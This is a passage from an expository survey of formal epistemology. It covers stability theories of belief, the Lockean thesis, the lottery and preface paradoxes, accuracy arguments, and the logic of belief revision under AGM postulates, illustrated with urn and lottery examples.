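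The other starting point is conditional belief. Suppose that when a person learns something compatible with her strongest belief B, she simply adds it to B, as the AGM theory recommends. Suppose also that whatever she believes on learning Y has a probability above t given Y. She still believes B on learning any Y compatible with B, so P(B given Y) is above t for every such Y, which means that B is stable by definition.

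Leitgeb concludes that the theory is robust because two plausible arguments lead to it. But the first assumes closure and the second assumes AGM's rule for adding information, so neither should persuade someone who follows Kyburg in rejecting the rule And.

He also applies the theory to a case from the history of science, using probabilities from the philosopher Jon Dorling. Astronomers observed an acceleration of the moon that conflicted with Newtonian mechanics if tidal friction was negligible. Given the observation, the relevant part of Newtonian mechanics has a probability of 0.8976, and the hypothesis that tidal friction is negligible has a probability of 0.003. The probability that the mechanics is right and friction is not negligible is therefore at least 0.89, more than three times the probability of all the other possibilities together. So at a threshold of 0.75, a scientist should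 keep believing the mechanics and reject the hypothesis about friction.

### The Humean thesis

In 2017 Leitgeb defended a looser view, the Humean thesis on belief. Mierzewski explains that it requires a person's strongest belief to be stable but allows it to be any stable proposition. Take an urn with 60 red, 25 green, 10 blue and 5 yellow balls, and a stability threshold of 1/2. Under the stability rule, the observer should believe "red". The Humean thesis also allows her strongest belief to be "red or green", "not yellow", or only what is certain. These four options correspond to Lockean thresholds of 0.6, 0.85, 0.95 and 1, so choosing one amounts to choosing a threshold.

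Credences then constrain beliefs without determining them, and the thesis permits someone to believe only certainties. One argument for the stricter rule is that it comes as close to the Lockean thesis at the threshold t as stability permits, because it includes as many high-credence propositions as possible.

### Keeping what one believes

Mierzewski mainly asks which logic the stability rule generates when a person learns by conditionalisation. The person updates her credences on A and then applies the rule to the updated credences. A |~ B holds when the strongest proposition that is stable after she learns A entails B, or when P(A) is 0.

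Reflexivity, Left Equivalence and Right Weakening hold, and And holds because beliefs are closed. Rational Monotony also holds, although the threshold relation and the odds rule both violate it. Suppose that A |~ C and not A |~ ¬B, and let S be the strongest stable proposition after learning A.

1. S entails C, because A |~ C. S is compatible with B, because otherwise A |~ ¬B would hold.
2. Each possibility in S has more than t/(1 − t) times the total probability of the A-possibilities outside S.
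3. Learning B as well can only shrink that total, and conditionalisation preserves the ratios between the possibilities that remain. So S∧B is stable after learning A∧B.
4. The strongest stable proposition after learning A∧B therefore entails S∧B, which entails C.

The argument works at every threshold. When A is a tautology, the argument shows that the rule satisfies the AGM postulate of Preservation, by which learning something consistent with one's beliefs removes none of them. Cautious Monotony follows too, since a person who gives A nonzero credence and believes B on learning A doesn't also believe ¬B.

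In the urn example with a threshold of 1/2, someone who follows the Lockean thesis believes both "not blue" and "not green", but she loses "not green" if she learns that the ball is not red. Someone who follows the stability rule believes only "not blue", and she keeps that belief when she learns the same thing. She never believed "not green", because learning that the ball is not red would undermine it.

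### The same belief on either answer

The rule Or fails. Mierzewski's example is an urn with 4 red, 3 green and 3 blue balls, and a threshold of 1/2. If the observer learns that the ball is green, she believes that it is not blue. If she learns that it is not green, 4 red and 3 blue balls remain, so she believes that it is red and therefore not blue. But before learning either, she doesn't believe that it is not blue. "Red" is not stable, because only 4 of the 10 balls are red. No pair of colours is stable either, because each pair includes a colour with only 3 balls and leaves out at least 3 balls.

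She would believe "not blue" whether she learned "green" or "not green", and she knows that one of them is true. Her credence in "not blue" falls from 0.7 to 0.57 if she learns "not green", so she acquires the belief from evidence against it, which cannot happen under the Lockean thesis.

This happens because stability depends on what she could still learn. Before she knows whether the ball is green, learning "not red" would lower the probability of "not blue" to 1/2, so "not blue" is not stable. Once she knows, that evidence no longer makes it unstable. If the ball is green, it cannot be blue. If it is not green, learning "not red" would tell her that it is blue, and stability ignores evidence that contradicts the belief.

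The failure doesn't depend on green and blue having equal numbers of balls. In the urn with 42 red, 33 green and 25 blue balls, the observer with a threshold of 0.6 believes only what is certain. If she learned that the ball was green, she would again believe "not blue". She would also believe it if she learned that the ball wasn't green, because 42 is more than 1.5 times 25. Mierzewski notes that for every threshold below 1, a region of credences violates Or.

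Weak Or, which every threshold relation obeys, fails in the same example, while the other rules of System O all hold. Some rule of System O had to fail, because adding And to System O gives System P, which includes Or, and the stability rule obeys And but not Or. The stability rule is therefore weaker than plain conditional probability for reasoning by cases, but stronger for keeping beliefs.

It does permit a limited form of Or. Call a possibility atypical of A if it is compatible with A but a person who learned A would rule it out. If A |~ C and B |~ C, then A∨B |~ C, provided that everything atypical of A is in B and everything atypical of B is in A. In one of Mierzewski's examples, an animal is a sparrow (40 per cent), a turtle (20), a pit viper (20), a king cobra (16) or a platypus (4). Someone who learns that it lays eggs should believe that it is not a platypus, and so should someone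 who learns that it is venomous. The platypus is the only atypical animal in each group, and it belongs to both, so someone who learns only that the animal lays eggs or is venomous should also believe that it is not a platypus.

Whether the failure of Or is a serious fault depends partly on how one reads "on learning A, believe B". If it is read as a plan that the person knows she has, then she knows she is committed to believing "not blue" whether she learns that the ball is green or that it is not, and her refusal to believe it now looks odd. Mierzewski compares Or to the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle: if you would choose an action on learning that something is true, and also on learning that it is false, you should choose it now.

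A |~ B can also describe the effect of learning A. A can be true without her having learned it, so although the ball must be green or not green, she may have learned neither. On this reading, the two premises concern events that may never happen, so there is less reason to expect the conclusion. Mierzewski remains neutral between the readings.

This excuse is most plausible when no answer is coming. Suppose instead that a friend is about to look at the ball and say whether it is green. The observer now knows that in a minute she will believe "not blue", whichever answer she gets. A defender of the rule has to hold that it is still reasonable for her to wait for the answer before believing "not blue". Lin and Kelly's results suggest that anyone who wants Rational Monotony may have to accept something like this.

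### Learning what one already believes

Cut fails as well. Suppose a ball is drawn at random from an urn with 40 red, 35 green and 25 blue balls, and the threshold is 1/2. "Not blue" is the strongest stable proposition, since red and green each have more balls than blue, while "red" has only 40 balls against 60 of the other colours. Now the observer learns that the ball is not blue, which she already believed. The probability of red rises to 40/75, or about 0.53, so she now believes that the ball is red.

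She believed "not blue" and would believe "red" on learning "not blue", so by Cut she should have believed "red" at the start. The example also violates the AGM postulate of Inclusion, which requires all her new beliefs to follow from her old beliefs plus what she learned. Her old beliefs and "not blue" imply only that the ball is red or green.

This failure seems easier to accept than the failure of Or. Her initial credence in "red" was 0.4, so Cut would have had her believe something probably false. Although she already believes "not blue" at 0.75, the 25 blue balls count against "red" until she learns that the ball is not blue.

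Under the Humean thesis, she can avoid the extra belief by keeping the original chain of stable propositions. When she learns something, she takes the strongest proposition in the chain that is compatible with it and adds what she learned. This always produces an AGM revision. On learning "not blue", she would believe "red or green" and nothing stronger. That belief is still stable, since it is now certain, but it is no longer the strongest stable proposition. To satisfy the Lockean thesis, her threshold has to be above 0.53, since otherwise "red" would count as a belief. Her original threshold of 0.75 works here, but in other cases she must change it, and Mierzewski doubts that anyone has a reason to do so who doesn't already accept the AGM postulates.

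Learning "not red" is such a case. Her threshold must start above 0.65, or she would also believe "not green". When she learns "not red", she believes "green" with a credence of only 0.58, so her threshold has to fall.

### Why no ordering will do

AGM revision and the odds rule both order possibilities by plausibility, and learning something only restricts that ordering to the possibilities that remain. No such ordering can reproduce the stability rule. For the urn of 40 red, 35 green and 25 blue balls, red and green would both have to be among the most plausible possibilities at the start, so neither could be more plausible than the other. Ruling out blue wouldn't change how they compare, so the agent would still have no opinion about which of the two was drawn. But under the stability rule, she then believes "red".

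Mierzewski therefore uses a selection function, which assigns to each proposition A the set of possibilities that the person still takes seriously on learning A. It need not come from any ordering. Mierzewski's representation theorem gives the conditions under which a selection function comes from some set of credences by the stability rule. For a threshold of 1/2, they are as follows:

- she takes at least one possibility seriously, whatever possible thing she learns, and only possibilities compatible with it;
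- the function satisfies the condition that corresponds to Rational Monotony;
- it satisfies the limited form of Or from the platypus example;
- it satisfies a cancellation condition, adapted from the logician Dana Scott's 1964 work on comparing probabilities without numbers.

The result depends mainly on the cancellation condition. Because of the test on single possibilities, all her plans for revision depend on comparing one possibility with a group of others. At a threshold of 1/2, she believes "red" on learning "red, green or blue" exactly when red is more probable than green and blue together. Suppose she does, but would not believe "red" on learning "red, green or yellow". Then red is more probable than green and blue together but not more probable than green and yellow together, so yellow must be more probable than blue, and she has to believe "yellow" on learning "blue or yellow".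 The condition generalises this to lists of comparisons of any length. If every possibility occurs equally often on the two sides, and the first side of each comparison is at least as probable as the second, then no first side can be strictly more probable.

The conditions mention no probabilities, but Mierzewski acknowledges that they implicitly encode probabilistic constraints. They also depend on the threshold. Suppose someone believes "red" on learning "red or green", and "green" on learning "green or blue" or "green or yellow", but doesn't believe "red" on learning "red, blue or yellow". At a threshold of 1/2, an urn with 32 red, 28 green, 20 blue and 20 yellow balls gives this pattern. No urn gives it at a threshold of 2/3, because red would have to be more than twice as probable as green, and green more than twice as probable as blue or yellow. Red would then be more than twice as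 probable as blue and yellow together, so the person would believe "red" on learning "red, blue or yellow". Mierzewski proves a general version of the theorem for all rational thresholds, and shows that of any two thresholds, the lower one permits patterns that the higher one excludes.

### When probability is spread evenly

In a fair lottery all the tickets have the same probability, so no proposition with probability below 1 is stable, and the stability rule forbids believing that any particular ticket will lose. Leitgeb thinks this is right, because the person's credences give her little guidance about what to believe and she ought to be cautious. He adds that with three possibilities and a threshold of 1/2, almost all distributions of credence have a stable proposition with probability below 1.

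At a threshold of 1/2, a proposition with probability below 1 can be stably probable just because one possibility is less probable than each of the others, so the existence of such propositions is less reassuring than it sounds. In a lottery of a million tickets with very slightly different chances, the person believes that the least likely ticket will lose but has no opinion on the second least likely.

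Under the rule, a proposition can also be very probable and still not be believed. Suppose that either the guard (probability 0.01) or one of 1,000 equally suspect visitors (0.99 in total) stole a painting. Each visitor has a probability of about 0.001, a tenth of the guard's, so "the guard is innocent" is not stable, though its probability is 0.99. Someone who thinks 0.99 is enough for belief will count this against the rule. A defender can answer that the guard is the single most likely thief, and that someone who learned that the thief was either the guard or a certain visitor would suspect the guard.

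### How finely to divide the possibilities

If the question about the painting is only whether the thief was the guard or a visitor, 0.99 outweighs 0.01 and she believes that the guard is innocent. Her beliefs therefore depend on how she divides the possibilities, as they do under the odds rule, but the dependence is milder. Under the odds rule, marking half the red balls X and half Y led the observer to believe that the ball was not red. Under the stability rule with a threshold of 1/2, the same marking only makes her stop believing that it is not blue. In general, a finer division can remove beliefs about the original question but never adds any, because if one possibility outweighs everything outside a stable proposition, so does any larger possibility that contains it.

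Beliefs from different questions can still jointly imply a proposition whose probability is below the threshold. For a yes-or-no question, a proposition is stable exactly when its probability is above t, so the stability rule coincides with the Lockean thesis. At a threshold of 0.6, the observer of the urn with 42 red, 33 green and 25 blue balls believes "not green" if she asks only whether the ball is green, and "not blue" if she asks only whether it is blue. Together these beliefs imply that the ball is red, but her credence in that is only 0.42.

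Leitgeb defines stability relative to the propositions a person is interested in at a given time, so a defender can reply that she should not combine beliefs from different occasions. To combine them, she has to ask about all three colours at once, and at a threshold of 0.6 she then holds neither belief.

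## Whether rational beliefs must be closed under conjunction

The odds rule and the stability rule both guarantee that beliefs are closed under conjunction, but they make belief depend on how a person divides the possibilities. Accepting this dependence makes sense only if rational beliefs have to be closed. Kyburg and Makinson each described a case in which rational beliefs seem not to be closed.

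### The lottery and the preface

In Kyburg's lottery, a person should believe of each of the million tickets that it will lose, but not that they all will, so Kyburg gave up the rule And. He argued that if high probability is ever enough for accepting a hypothesis, it is enough for "ticket 1 will lose", because this case is hard to distinguish from a well-supported statistical hypothesis.

Someone who wants to keep the rule And can instead deny that a person should believe that any particular ticket will lose, for example by holding that belief requires certainty. Makinson reports Kyburg's 1963 reply that requiring certainty would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world.

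The preface paradox can be stated without probabilities. In 1964 Makinson, then a graduate student who had not heard of Kyburg's work, read a textbook on the foundations of mathematics whose author accepted responsibility in the preface for the errors that surely remained. The author believed each statement in the book, and also believed that at least one of them was false. These beliefs cannot all be true, but the author seems more rational than one who expects to have made no mistakes. Makinson published the puzzle in 1965 and concluded that it can be rational to hold beliefs one knows to be incompatible.

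The two paradoxes challenge different requirements. Beliefs are jointly consistent if they could all be true together, and they are closed under conjunction if a person who believes two things also believes that both are true. If a person has finitely many beliefs and they are closed under conjunction, they are jointly consistent unless one of them is a contradiction. But beliefs can be consistent without being closed, like those of the observer who believes "not green" and "not blue" but not their conjunction, "red".

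### How many beliefs it takes

A person who follows the Lockean thesis never believes a contradiction, and if the threshold is above 1/2, she never believes both a proposition and its negation. Her beliefs can then be inconsistent only in groups of three or more, and the threshold determines how large such a group must be.

Suppose that n of her beliefs cannot all be true. Then at least one of them is false in every possibility, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. Each of these probabilities is at most 1 − t, so n(1 − t) must be at least 1. Any group of fewer than 1/(1 − t) beliefs is therefore consistent. An inconsistent group must contain at least three beliefs at a threshold of 0.6, ten at 0.9, and a hundred at 0.99.

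A fair lottery reaches this limit exactly. If there are ten tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.9 probability of losing, so at a threshold of 0.9 the person believes of each ticket that it will lose. Exactly one of these beliefs is false, so their probabilities of error add up to 1. If she drops any one of them, the other nine are consistent.

A book usually needs more statements than that. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, each statement in the book has a probability of 0.95, and errors are independent. The author's credence that the book contains an error reaches 0.95 only when it has 59 statements. If errors never occurred together, 19 statements would be enough. If the statements were all true or all false together, the probability of an error would stay at 0.05 however long the book was, and the author should believe that it contains none.

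### What consistency would cost

Foley argued that a ban on inconsistent beliefs would make people too cautious. Makinson works out what the ban would require of the book's author, who could become consistent in three ways. She can drop her belief that the book contains errors, but then she would be overconfident in the text as a whole. She can delete statements until she no longer expects any errors, but the book would then be very thin. If errors are independent and each statement has a probability of 0.95, she could keep only 13 of 100 statements and still have a book that is more likely than not free of error. She can also recheck every statement, which is the best option while it is feasible, but each round takes time and finds fewer mistakes than the last.

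In the lottery, the only way to become consistent is to suspend judgement about the tickets until the draw. This has drawbacks too, as in Makinson's example of a friend who spends far too much on lottery tickets. Someone with no view on whether the friend's tickets will lose has less reason to speak up, and may keep quiet in the hope that one wins.

The usual objection to inconsistent beliefs is that in classical logic everything follows from them. But to derive an absurd conclusion, one must conjoin enough of the beliefs to reach a contradiction, and each use of the And rule can lower the probability. Makinson proposes tolerating an inconsistency when the smallest group of conflicting beliefs is large and removing the conflict would have serious drawbacks, provided that one uses And sparingly. If the threshold is high, the Lockean thesis ensures that every conflicting group is large.

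### Scoring beliefs by their accuracy

The accuracy argument derives the Lockean thesis from the aim of having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. Suppose a true belief is worth R, a false one is worth −W, and having no belief on the matter is worth 0. If a person's credence in a proposition is c, the expected value of believing it is cR − (1 − c)W. This is at least 0 exactly when c is at least W/(R + W). If R is 1 and W is 4, the threshold is 0.8.

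Kenny Easwaran proved this result in the form that Dorst uses in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*. Dorst sets out the assumptions that the value of a belief depends only on whether it is true, that the value of a set of beliefs is the sum of the values of its members, and that a rational person has the beliefs with the highest expected value. A false belief must also be worse than a true belief is good, which puts the threshold above 1/2.

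Carl Hempel and Isaac Levi had already weighed the gains from true beliefs against the losses from false ones in the 1960s, but they required beliefs to be closed under conjunction from the start. According to Dorst, only this requirement kept them from arriving at the Lockean thesis. Accuracy alone doesn't support closure, because each belief is evaluated separately. Suppose a true belief gains 1 and a false belief loses 4 (R = 1, W = 4). Two propositions that each have a credence of 0.85 are then both worth believing, with an expected value of 0.25 each. But if their conjunction has a credence of 0.7, believing it has an expected value of −0.5.

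The argument also extends to conditional belief. Suppose a plan to believe B on learning A scores R if A and B are true, −W if A is true and B is false, and 0 if A is false. If P(A) is positive, the plan's expected score is at least 0 exactly when P(B given A) is at least W/(R + W). *Dutch Strategies Accuracy Dominance Lockean Beliefs and their Plannings* (2025) proves a general theorem of this kind, that the best way for a person to update her beliefs, according to her present credences, is an almost Lockean plan.

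### Consistency and risk

The ratio of W to R looks like a measure of caution, since someone who fears error more sets W higher. Richard Pettigrew's book *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* examines arguments for representing a person's attitude to risk by this ratio. In the lottery, a very cautious person does not insist on consistency, contrary to what one might expect.

We can use the ten-ticket lottery again, with R = 1 and W = 4, and score only beliefs of the form "this ticket will lose".

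| Tickets she believes will lose | Score if one of them wins | Score if another ticket wins | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Five | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Nine | 4 | 9 | 4.5 |
| All ten | 5 | – | 5 |

If she holds all ten beliefs, she is inconsistent, but she is certain to have nine true beliefs and one false one, for a score of 5. If she holds only nine, she is consistent, but she has a 90 per cent chance of scoring 4 and a 10 per cent chance of scoring 9, for an average of 4.5. Preferring this gamble to a certain 5 is risk-seeking. So if accuracy is all that matters, only a taste for risk could justify consistency here.

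The preface works the same way. Suppose a book makes 100 statements, each with a probability of 0.95 of being true, and that the errors are independent. If the author also believes that the book contains an error, she gains 1 if it does, which has a probability of 0.994, and loses 4 if it doesn't. The extra belief lowers her score only when every statement is true, which is when her other beliefs already score highest. Refusing it for the sake of consistency would therefore help her only in a case that has a probability of 0.006.

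Defenders of consistency can object that consistency gives a set of beliefs value beyond that of the individual beliefs. In the lottery with ten tickets, a bonus of more than 0.5 for consistency would make nine beliefs better than ten. But the believer would then have to choose which ticket to leave out, although all are equally likely to win. If she treats them alike, she can be consistent only by having no belief about any of them, so the bonus would have to exceed 5, or 999,995 in the lottery with a million tickets.

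Dorst also shows that the argument works without adding up the values of individual beliefs, as long as adding a true belief always improves a set of beliefs and adding a false one always makes it worse. Someone who values consistency for its own sake will reject this condition, because a true belief can make a set inconsistent. Dorst replies in effect that consistency is not a form of accuracy. The dispute is then about whether beliefs have any purpose other than being true.

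### Beliefs as premises

Defenders of closure argue that people need to be able to combine their beliefs, because they use them as premises in reasoning and planning and assert them to others who will rely on them. Suppose a traveller believes that her train will be on time, that the bus will meet it and that the ferry will run, with a credence of 0.9 in each. If these are independent, the probability of all three is about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.9 for belief, she believes each of them but doesn't believe that she will reach the island tonight, though she knows that she will if all three are true. If she can't combine her beliefs and has to go back to her credences at every step, it is hard to see what the beliefs are for, since she could have planned with the credences alone.

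The same complaint applies to arguments between people. Someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument seems bound to accept its conclusion, and if she refuses, we expect her to say which premise she rejects.

One reply is that closure would mislead the traveller, since her chance of being stranded is more than one in four. Makinson makes a similar objection to the policy of treating every accepted conclusion as certain until one has reason to withdraw it. The policy saves effort, but it leads to the lottery paradox, and it would justify all the rules of classical logic, including Monotony as well as And.

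Foley and Thorn both argued against closure on the grounds that, if credences below 1 are enough for belief, closure requires people to believe longer and longer conjunctions, which can be extremely improbable. Thorn later accepted that Leitgeb's work had defeated this argument. The argument assumes that a person first believes whatever is probable enough and only then conjoins her beliefs. The stability rule instead applies to the whole set of beliefs, and permits only beliefs whose conjunction is itself probable.

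But someone who accepts such a rule has to accept its verdict on the preface. Suppose the author of the book with 100 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.95, asks exactly which of them are true. The rules then give these results:

| Rule | What the author believes | Probability that all her beliefs are true |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.95 | each statement, and that there is an error | 0 |
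| Odds rule with q below 19 | that there is no error | 0.006 |
| Stability rule at 1/2 | only that at least one statement is true | almost 1 |

The odds rule has this effect because a perfect book is 19 times as probable as one whose only error is in statement 7, and the same is true for every other statement. Books with more errors are even less probable, so the rule excludes every possibility except a perfect book. In 1876 the logician John Venn discussed a similar case, in which many alternatives are each improbable and one is slightly more probable than the others. Makinson quotes him as saying that accepting the most plausible alternative, whatever its absolute probability, "seems distinctly an error".

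Under the stability rule, each combination of true and false statements that the author doesn't exclude must be more probable than all the combinations she excludes put together. She therefore can't exclude the possibility that 99 or more of the statements are false, because the 100 ways for exactly 99 to be false are together more than five times as probable as any one way for 98 to be false. The same problem arises for every smaller number of false statements, so she can exclude only the possibility that all 100 are false, and she doesn't believe any individual statement in her book.

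A defender of either rule can reply that an author considers the statements in her book one question at a time. If she asks only whether statement 7 is true, both rules let her believe it, provided that q is below 19 and the stability threshold is below 0.95. Her beliefs about the 100 statements then answer 100 different questions, so they need not be closed under conjunction. The traveller's three beliefs also answer three different questions. To guarantee that she can combine them in a plan, she has to ask about the train, the bus and the ferry together, and she may then no longer believe all three.

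Valid arguments also keep much of their force under the Lockean thesis. If n beliefs are inconsistent, at least one of them should have a credence of at most 1 − 1/n. A contradiction among five beliefs therefore shows that at least one should have a credence of at most 0.8, so someone with a threshold of 0.9 should give up at least one of them. With 500 beliefs the limit is 0.998, so a contradiction among them does not by itself require her to give up any.

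Dorst accepts that people rely in reasoning on an important attitude that rules out the alternatives, but denies that this attitude is belief. Part of the evidence is how people talk. It sounds odd to say "The dog is probably outside, but I don't think she is." When told that there is a 70 per cent chance of rain, people readily say they think it will rain, and few would hesitate to say they think a friend's lottery ticket will lose. But what people ordinarily mean by "think" may be looser than what Leitgeb or Lin and Kelly mean by belief.

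Littlejohn (2024) suggests that disputes of this kind are hard to resolve because the two sides may have different attitudes in mind, and argues only that on at least one important notion of belief, a person can rationally hold beliefs that she knows to be inconsistent. If so, the traveller can think that each connection will work without having taken any of these claims as a premise for her plans. The Lockean thesis could then be right about what she thinks, while closure applies to her premises. Defenders of closure would still have to explain how people should choose their premises, and opponents would have to explain why taking something as a premise doesn't count as believing it.

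### A norm for short arguments

Another response is to require something weaker than consistency. Eva starts with a two-ticket lottery. Someone who believes that ticket 1 will lose, ticket 2 will lose and one of them will win is plainly irrational, though the same pattern seems acceptable with a million tickets. He therefore proposes a weak consistency norm, which forbids believing all the premises of a valid argument with at most two premises while disbelieving its conclusion. A person may still have no opinion on the conclusion, as the observer has none on "red".

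Whether she is sure to comply with the norm depends on the threshold t. If two premises each have a credence of at least t, their conclusion has a credence of at least 2t − 1. She disbelieves the conclusion if its credence is at most 1 − t, so she is sure to comply exactly when 2t − 1 is greater than 1 − t, which means that t is above 2/3. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a ball is drawn at random from an urn with 34 red, 33 green and 33 blue balls. She violates the norm because she believes that the ball is not green (0.67) and not blue (0.67), but disbelieves that it is red (0.34).

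The general result, which Eva credits to James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens, is that a valid argument with n premises is safe in this sense if and only if t is above n/(n + 1). This restates the earlier limit on inconsistent beliefs, since believing n premises and disbelieving the conclusion means holding n + 1 inconsistent beliefs, which is impossible when n + 1 is less than 1/(1 − t). Arguments with up to three premises are safe at a threshold of 0.8, those with up to eight at 0.9, and those with up to 98 at 0.99.

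In 1999 Hawthorne and Bovens used versions of the two paradoxes to connect a person's beliefs with her degrees of confidence. For example, if someone believes that a given ticket will lose in a fair lottery with 50 tickets, but not in one with 20, her threshold for belief is above 0.95 and at most 0.98. She should then accept that a set of 50 of her beliefs can be inconsistent, as in the larger lottery, but that a set of 20 or fewer cannot.

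Why should the norm stop at two premises? With a threshold of 0.7 and a four-ticket lottery, a person believes that tickets 1, 2 and 3 will each lose (0.75) and disbelieves that all three will (0.25). Eva has no objection to a stricter norm. He thinks that the exact limit is vague, like the age at which a child may be left alone for an hour, but that it can't be lower than two. The Lockean thesis can satisfy any such limit if the threshold is high enough, but no threshold below 1 satisfies all of them.

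### From the norm to Stalnaker's logic

Eva then applies the norm to arguments that contain conditionals. He counts a person as disbelieving "if A, B" when P(B given A) is at most 1 − t. He also assumes the "hopeful premise" that some way of reasoning is guaranteed never to break a norm of rationality. Suppose a rule with at most two premises is valid, but at every threshold someone could believe its premises and disbelieve its conclusion. Then nobody could be sure of obeying the norm, which contradicts the hopeful premise. So for any valid rule with at most two premises, there must be some threshold at which nobody can believe the premises and disbelieve the conclusion.

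For the rules of System P that fail under a probability threshold, the answer follows from the lowest probability that each rule allows its conclusion to have. The same is true of two familiar rules for unconditional conclusions: modus ponens, which infers B from A and "if A, B", and modus tollens, which infers ¬A from ¬B and "if A, B".

| Rule | Lowest credence in the conclusion | Safe when t is above |
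|---|---|---|
| And | 2t − 1 | 0.667 |
| Cut, modus ponens | t² | 0.618 |
| Cautious Monotony, modus tollens | (2t − 1)/t | 0.618 |
| Or | t/(2 − t) | 0.586 |

(Eva gives 0.618 for Or as well, but its lowest credence yields the slightly smaller number.) All of these rules are safe above 2/3, which he already had reason to require. Other well-known rules are not safe at any threshold, including Monotony and the inference from "A or B" to "if not A, B", which fails in the earlier case of "either the ball is not blue, or it is green".

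Eva sorts 22 rules in this way and compares the results with three accounts of what "if A, B" means. On the material account, it is true unless A is true and B is false. On the strict account, it is true when that combination is impossible. On Robert Stalnaker's account, it is true when, among the possible worlds where A is true, B is true in the one most like the actual world. The first two accounts validate Monotony and contraposition, which are not safe at any threshold. Stalnaker's account validates exactly the rules on the list that are safe at thresholds above 2/3.

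In Stalnaker's logic, denying "if A, B" amounts to asserting "if A, not B", because B is either true or false in the closest world in which A is true. Eva's definition of disbelief has the same effect, since P(B given A) is at most 1 − t exactly when P(¬B given A) is at least t. A person can still have no opinion on either conditional. The observer, for example, has no opinion on "if the ball is not red, it is green".

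Stalnaker had hoped to find truth conditions that fit the Ramsey test. He also proposed that a person's credence in "if A, B" should equal her P(B given A), but in 1976 David Lewis proved that this leads to absurd results. Eva recovers the link to the Ramsey test without that equation, because he needs only the threshold for believing a conditional. His argument shows that Stalnaker's logic is the strongest that someone who accepts the norms can adopt, but not that weaker logics are wrong. It also depends on the hopeful premise that it is possible to be sure of following every rule of rationality, which he admits may be false.

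Stalnaker's logic contains the rule And, which can be applied repeatedly to conjoin a million premises. The resulting argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if its premises are. But the norm applies only to arguments with at most two premises, so a person who accepts that logic can, without violating the norm, believe of each of a million tickets that it will lose and disbelieve that they all will lose.

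## What to keep and what to add when something is learned

Closure under conjunction concerns what a person believes at one time. Defenders and critics of the Lockean thesis also disagree about how her beliefs should change when she learns some proposition E. The AGM theory has six basic postulates about such changes.

- Closure: her new beliefs include everything they jointly entail.
- Success: she believes E.
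- Inclusion: all her new beliefs follow from her old beliefs together with E.
- Preservation: if E is consistent with her old beliefs, she keeps them all.
- Consistency: her new beliefs are consistent, unless E is itself a contradiction.
- Extensionality: learning a logically equivalent proposition would have had the same effect.

If E is consistent with her old beliefs, the postulates require her to believe exactly her old beliefs, E, and everything that follows from them. If E contradicts her old beliefs, the postulates leave her a wide choice, because Preservation doesn't apply and Inclusion permits anything, since everything follows from a contradiction.

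The usual motive for the postulates is minimal change. Someone who learns E should adopt the closed and consistent set of beliefs that contains E and differs least from the set she had. Giving up a belief that E doesn't contradict looks like a needless change. The logician Hans Rott disputes that minimal change is the foundation of the theory.

AGM works only for people whose beliefs are already closed under logical consequence. Suppose someone believes that it will rain and that her train will be late, but doesn't believe the conjunction. She then learns that it will either rain or not rain. By Preservation she keeps both beliefs, and by Closure she must now believe the conjunction. But learning a tautology can't give her a reason to believe the conjunction.

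### Revising by credence

*Two Approaches to Belief Revision* compares AGM with Lockean revision, in which a person who learns E conditionalises on it and then believes whatever has credence at least t. She therefore believes X after learning E exactly when E |~ X.

Lockean revision satisfies three of the postulates at every threshold. Success holds because P(E given E) is 1, and Extensionality holds because equivalent propositions have the same probabilities. The proof of Inclusion takes a few steps.

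1. P(¬X given E) is P(E∧¬X) divided by P(E). Since P(E) is at most 1, P(¬X given E) is at least P(E∧¬X).
2. Subtracting both from 1 shows that P(X given E) is at most P(¬E∨X).
3. If she believes X after learning E, then P(X given E) is at least t, so P(¬E∨X) was at least t before. She therefore already believed ¬E∨X, which together with E entails X.

Lockean revision violates Closure and Consistency in cases like the lottery. It also violates Preservation, as when the observer of the example urn learns "not blue" and stops believing "not green". But her beliefs weren't closed to begin with, so a defender of AGM could blame the loss of "not green" on the failure of Closure.

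The paper gives a case without this weakness. An urn holds ten objects: four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. Someone draws one at random, and the observer's threshold is 0.85. She believes that the object is black or a circle, which is true of nine of the ten. The only other propositions that reach 0.85 follow from this one, so her beliefs are closed and consistent. Then she learns that the object is red. Two of the three red objects are circles, so her credence in "black or a circle" falls to 2/3 and she gives it up. Her new beliefs, "red" and what follows from it, are also closed and consistent.

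By Preservation, she should have kept "black or a circle" and concluded that the object is a circle. The paper proves that whenever a person's beliefs are closed and Lockean revision makes her violate Preservation, she ends up with only some of the beliefs that AGM prescribes.

The paper concludes that AGM is the more risk-seeking policy. We can check this in the example by scoring beliefs for accuracy. If a true belief gains 3 points and a false one loses 17, the threshold is 17/20, or 0.85. Believing "circle" at a credence of 2/3 then has an expected score of 2 − 5.67, or about −3.67. This won't persuade someone who thinks beliefs are premises for reasoning and should not be scored one by one, but it shows how much expected accuracy Preservation loses here by the Lockean's own standard.

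### The golden threshold

At low thresholds, when a person learns that one of their beliefs is true, Lockean revision can replace another of their beliefs with its opposite. The paper calls the rule against this Very Weak Preservation and proves that Lockean revision obeys it at every threshold above about 0.618.

She will not come to disbelieve what she believed if the lowest credence to which the belief can fall, (2t − 1)/t, is greater than 1 − t, the highest credence at which she disbelieves a proposition. Multiplying both sides by t gives 2t − 1 > t − t², which simplifies to t² + t > 1. This holds when t is greater than (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, which is 1 divided by the golden ratio.

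The same number comes up when we ask how someone with closed and consistent beliefs can violate Preservation. Suppose she believes X, learns E, which is compatible with her beliefs, and stops believing X.

1. She didn't already believe E, because a person with closed beliefs never loses one of them by learning another. So P(E) was below t.
2. She lost X, so P(X given E) is below t. Multiplying the two probabilities, P(E∧X) was below t².
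3. She didn't believe ¬E∨¬X, because together with X it entails ¬E, and E was compatible with her beliefs. So P(¬E∨¬X) was below t, which means that P(E∧X) was above 1 − t.
4. Therefore 1 − t is less than t², and again t² + t > 1.

Jonathan Weisberg first proved this result, and Konstantin Genin found the shorter proof given here. A person with closed and consistent beliefs therefore always obeys Preservation at thresholds up to 0.618. The paper concludes that she obeys all six postulates, so defenders of AGM can accept a Lockean thesis with a threshold in this range.

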